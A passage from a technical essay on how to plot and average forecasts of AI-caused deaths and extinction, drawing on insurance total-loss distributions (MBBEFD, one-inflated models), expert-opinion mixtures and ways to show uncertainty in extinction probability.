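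The analyst can plot extinction as a separate mark in its own column, beside a curve that shows everything short of extinction. This prevents readers from mistaking the plateau for medium-sized disasters. The analyst has to subtract p from the curve, though, or anyone who adds the two parts will count extinction twice. Subtracting p lowers the superforecasters' curve at 800 million from 2.8 × 10^(−4) to 2.3 × 10^(−4). A dot is better than a bar because a bar on a logarithmic scale has no natural starting point.

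**A second panel for survivors** suits an audience that cares whether humanity could recover. It would be hard to fill in, because almost no forecaster has given probabilities for both 50 million survivors and 50,000.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a single number, which one sentence can state in full. Drawing it as a line from 1 death to W adds no information and may lead readers to think that someone has studied the smaller accidents.

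Some risk assessments replace deaths with a severity score from 1 to 10 and report the average, which removes the point mass. If an accident has a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 10, the score for extinction, the average is 1.9. An accident that always does slightly more than trivial harm could have the same average.

### Total losses in property insurance

Property insurers regularly draw curves that end in a point mass. A fire may damage 5% of a building or 60%, but it can't destroy more than all of it, and a noticeable share of claims are for the whole value. Bernegger (1997), in *The Swiss Re Exposure Curves and the MBBEFD Distribution Class*, introduced a family of distributions for this purpose. (The initials stand for Maxwell-Boltzmann, Bose-Einstein and Fermi-Dirac, three distributions from physics that have the same mathematical form.)

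Let X be the share of the building destroyed. Given that a loss has occurred, the chance that it exceeds x, for any x below 1, is

P(X > x) = (1 − b) / ((g − 1)b^(1−x) + 1 − gb)

and the chance of a total loss is P(X = 1) = 1/g. The parameter g therefore sets the point mass, and b sets how the curve falls on the way there. When b = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + (g − 1)x).

*Modeling lower-truncated and right-censored insurance claims* (Gatti and Wüthrich, 2023) gives the parameters of the standard curves that reinsurers use when they have little data of their own. One curve has b = 3.67 and g = 30.6.

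| Share of the building destroyed | Share of losses at least this large |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 3.3% |

Of the losses that destroy at least a tenth of a building, about one in five destroy all of it. The superforecasters' ratio of extinction to catastrophe for AI is almost the same, at 18%. So the shape of their forecast would be familiar to a property insurer, though it looks odd beside wars and pandemics. The curve for buildings is also nearly flat from 50% to 100%, although nobody assumed that buildings suffer either minor damage or total destruction.

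### Fitting the insurance formula to AI

The curve is the formula multiplied by λ, the yearly frequency of AI accidents that kill anyone, with x as the share of humanity killed. With b = 1, the superforecasters' two points give g = 11.7 and λ = 5.7 × 10^(−4). The curve passes through both points and fills in the range between them, with a height of 9.0 × 10^(−5) at 4 billion deaths.

On the left of the plot, the curve implies one fatal AI accident of any size every 1,750 years, which is absurd. Setting b to 3.67, as in the insurance example, and refitting g gives a value of about 90. The height at 4 billion deaths changes only to 7.4 × 10^(−5), but fatal accidents become eight times as frequent, or one every 230 years, which is still far too few. Two points at the right-hand end can't determine how often small accidents happen, so small accidents need a separate component with its own evidence.

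The reverse mistake, using small accidents to determine the point mass, is more tempting because records of small accidents will exist. Gatti and Wüthrich show the problem with 126,026 private property claims. The insurer paid the maximum on 3.4% of them, or about 4,300. When they fitted Bernegger's formula to all the claims at once, the estimated share was 2.0%, because the many small and medium claims largely determined g, which also fixes the point mass.

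They corrected this by letting the mass vary separately from the rest of the curve. Dutang, Gesmann and Spedicato, in *Exposure rating, destruction rate models and the mbbefd package*, call such a distribution "one-inflated". It scales any continuous curve for partial losses by 1 − q and puts probability q on total loss. An insurer can set q to the observed share of losses that are total.

An analyst of AI risk can use the same formula but has no observed share to check the result against. Fitting b and g to records of minor AI accidents would give a value for extinction to any number of decimal places. Gatti and Wüthrich knew that their 2.0% was wrong because they had 4,300 claims at the maximum. AI has caused no events at the maximum, so q has to come from the kind of judgement that the tournament collected.

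Insurers with few claims of their own can borrow a curve from similar buildings, but we have no data on similar planets from which to borrow a curve for humanity. The insurer must also decide what counts as the whole. Dutang and colleagues describe a factory whose buildings are far enough apart to stop a fire from spreading. The insurer might take the most valuable building as the largest plausible loss, and its destruction would then count as total even if most of the factory was still standing. Anyone who applies the model to humanity must similarly decide whether continents count as separate buildings, which they might for a war but not for a change in the atmosphere.

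### Averaging experts who disagree about the shape

Suppose expert A holds the two-outcome view, giving extinction a probability of 0.0001 per year and expecting no other AI disaster to kill more than 10,000 people. Expert B expects a smooth tail that follows F(N) = 0.1/√N until it bends down to zero just before W, as in the bounded models of war deaths.

| Deaths, N | Expert A | Expert B | Average |
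|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00055 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000055 |
| 8 billion (W) | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The averaged curve falls at first and then levels off. It ends at half of A's figure because, as Gatti and Wüthrich prove, the point mass of a mixture is the weighted mean of the point masses of its parts. Under the average, 91% of events with at least 100 million deaths are extinctions, compared with all of them for A and none for B. A plot that shows only the average presents a view that neither expert holds. It also hides that A and B give the same probability of at least a million deaths, even though all of A's probability there is for extinction and all of B's is for disasters with survivors.

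The average and the expected deaths it gives are correct for someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. But the weights should change as evidence comes in. If an AI disaster killed a million people next year, it would refute A, who had ruled out anything of the kind. All the weight would move to B, so the disaster would, strangely, reduce the plotted probability of extinction to zero.

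The problem arises because A assigns zero probability to medium-sized disasters and B assigns zero probability to extinction, when neither expert should rule these out completely. If each gave even a little weight to the other's model, the disaster would shift the average without removing the plateau.

Zeros distort a geometric mean even more, though some analysts prefer it for estimates that differ by powers of ten. The geometric mean of 0.0001 and 0 is 0, so a single estimate of zero removes the point mass. If B had estimated 10^(−8) instead, the geometric mean would be 10^(−6), while the ordinary mean would be about 5 × 10^(−5), fifty times higher.

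Forecasters' track records are little help in choosing the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a near-zero correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Equal weights are therefore as defensible as any others. An analyst who uses them can draw A's and B's curves as thin lines and their average as a thick one, so that readers can see what was averaged.

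### Showing how uncertain p is

On a plateau, the curve's height is the same number, p, at a million deaths and at a billion, so any error in p is the same at both points. A shaded band, the usual way to show uncertainty on a graph, makes it look as if the height could be too high at a million deaths and too low at a billion. The family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick proposed avoids this. Each curve has its own plateau, so readers can see that the whole plateau moves up or down together.

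Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to three values of p.

| p per year | Expected deaths per year | Ratio to the British limit at W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^(−7) | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 × 10^(−5) | 400,000 | 40 million |
| 5 × 10^(−3) | 40 million | 4 billion |

All three are far above the British line, so the uncertainty doesn't affect that test. It matters more when choosing a single height for the plateau. The median is 5 × 10^(−5), but the mean is 1.7 × 10^(−3), 34 times as high, because the largest value dominates the average. Expected deaths depend on the mean, which gives about 13 million a year, but a reader of a plot showing only the median would calculate 400,000.

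An analyst who thinks extinction may be impossible can't plot p = 0 on a logarithmic axis, but can add a note such as "30% chance that p is zero". The range of people's opinions is also different from the margin of error on a survey's median, which shrinks as more people answer, even if they still disagree by a factor of a million.

Whether p meets HSE's limit on individual risk, 1 in 10,000 per year, can also depend on the choice between median and mean. The median of the three values is half the limit, but the mean is 17 times the limit. A person who gives the three values equal weight should use the mean, because that is their probability of being killed by AI this year.
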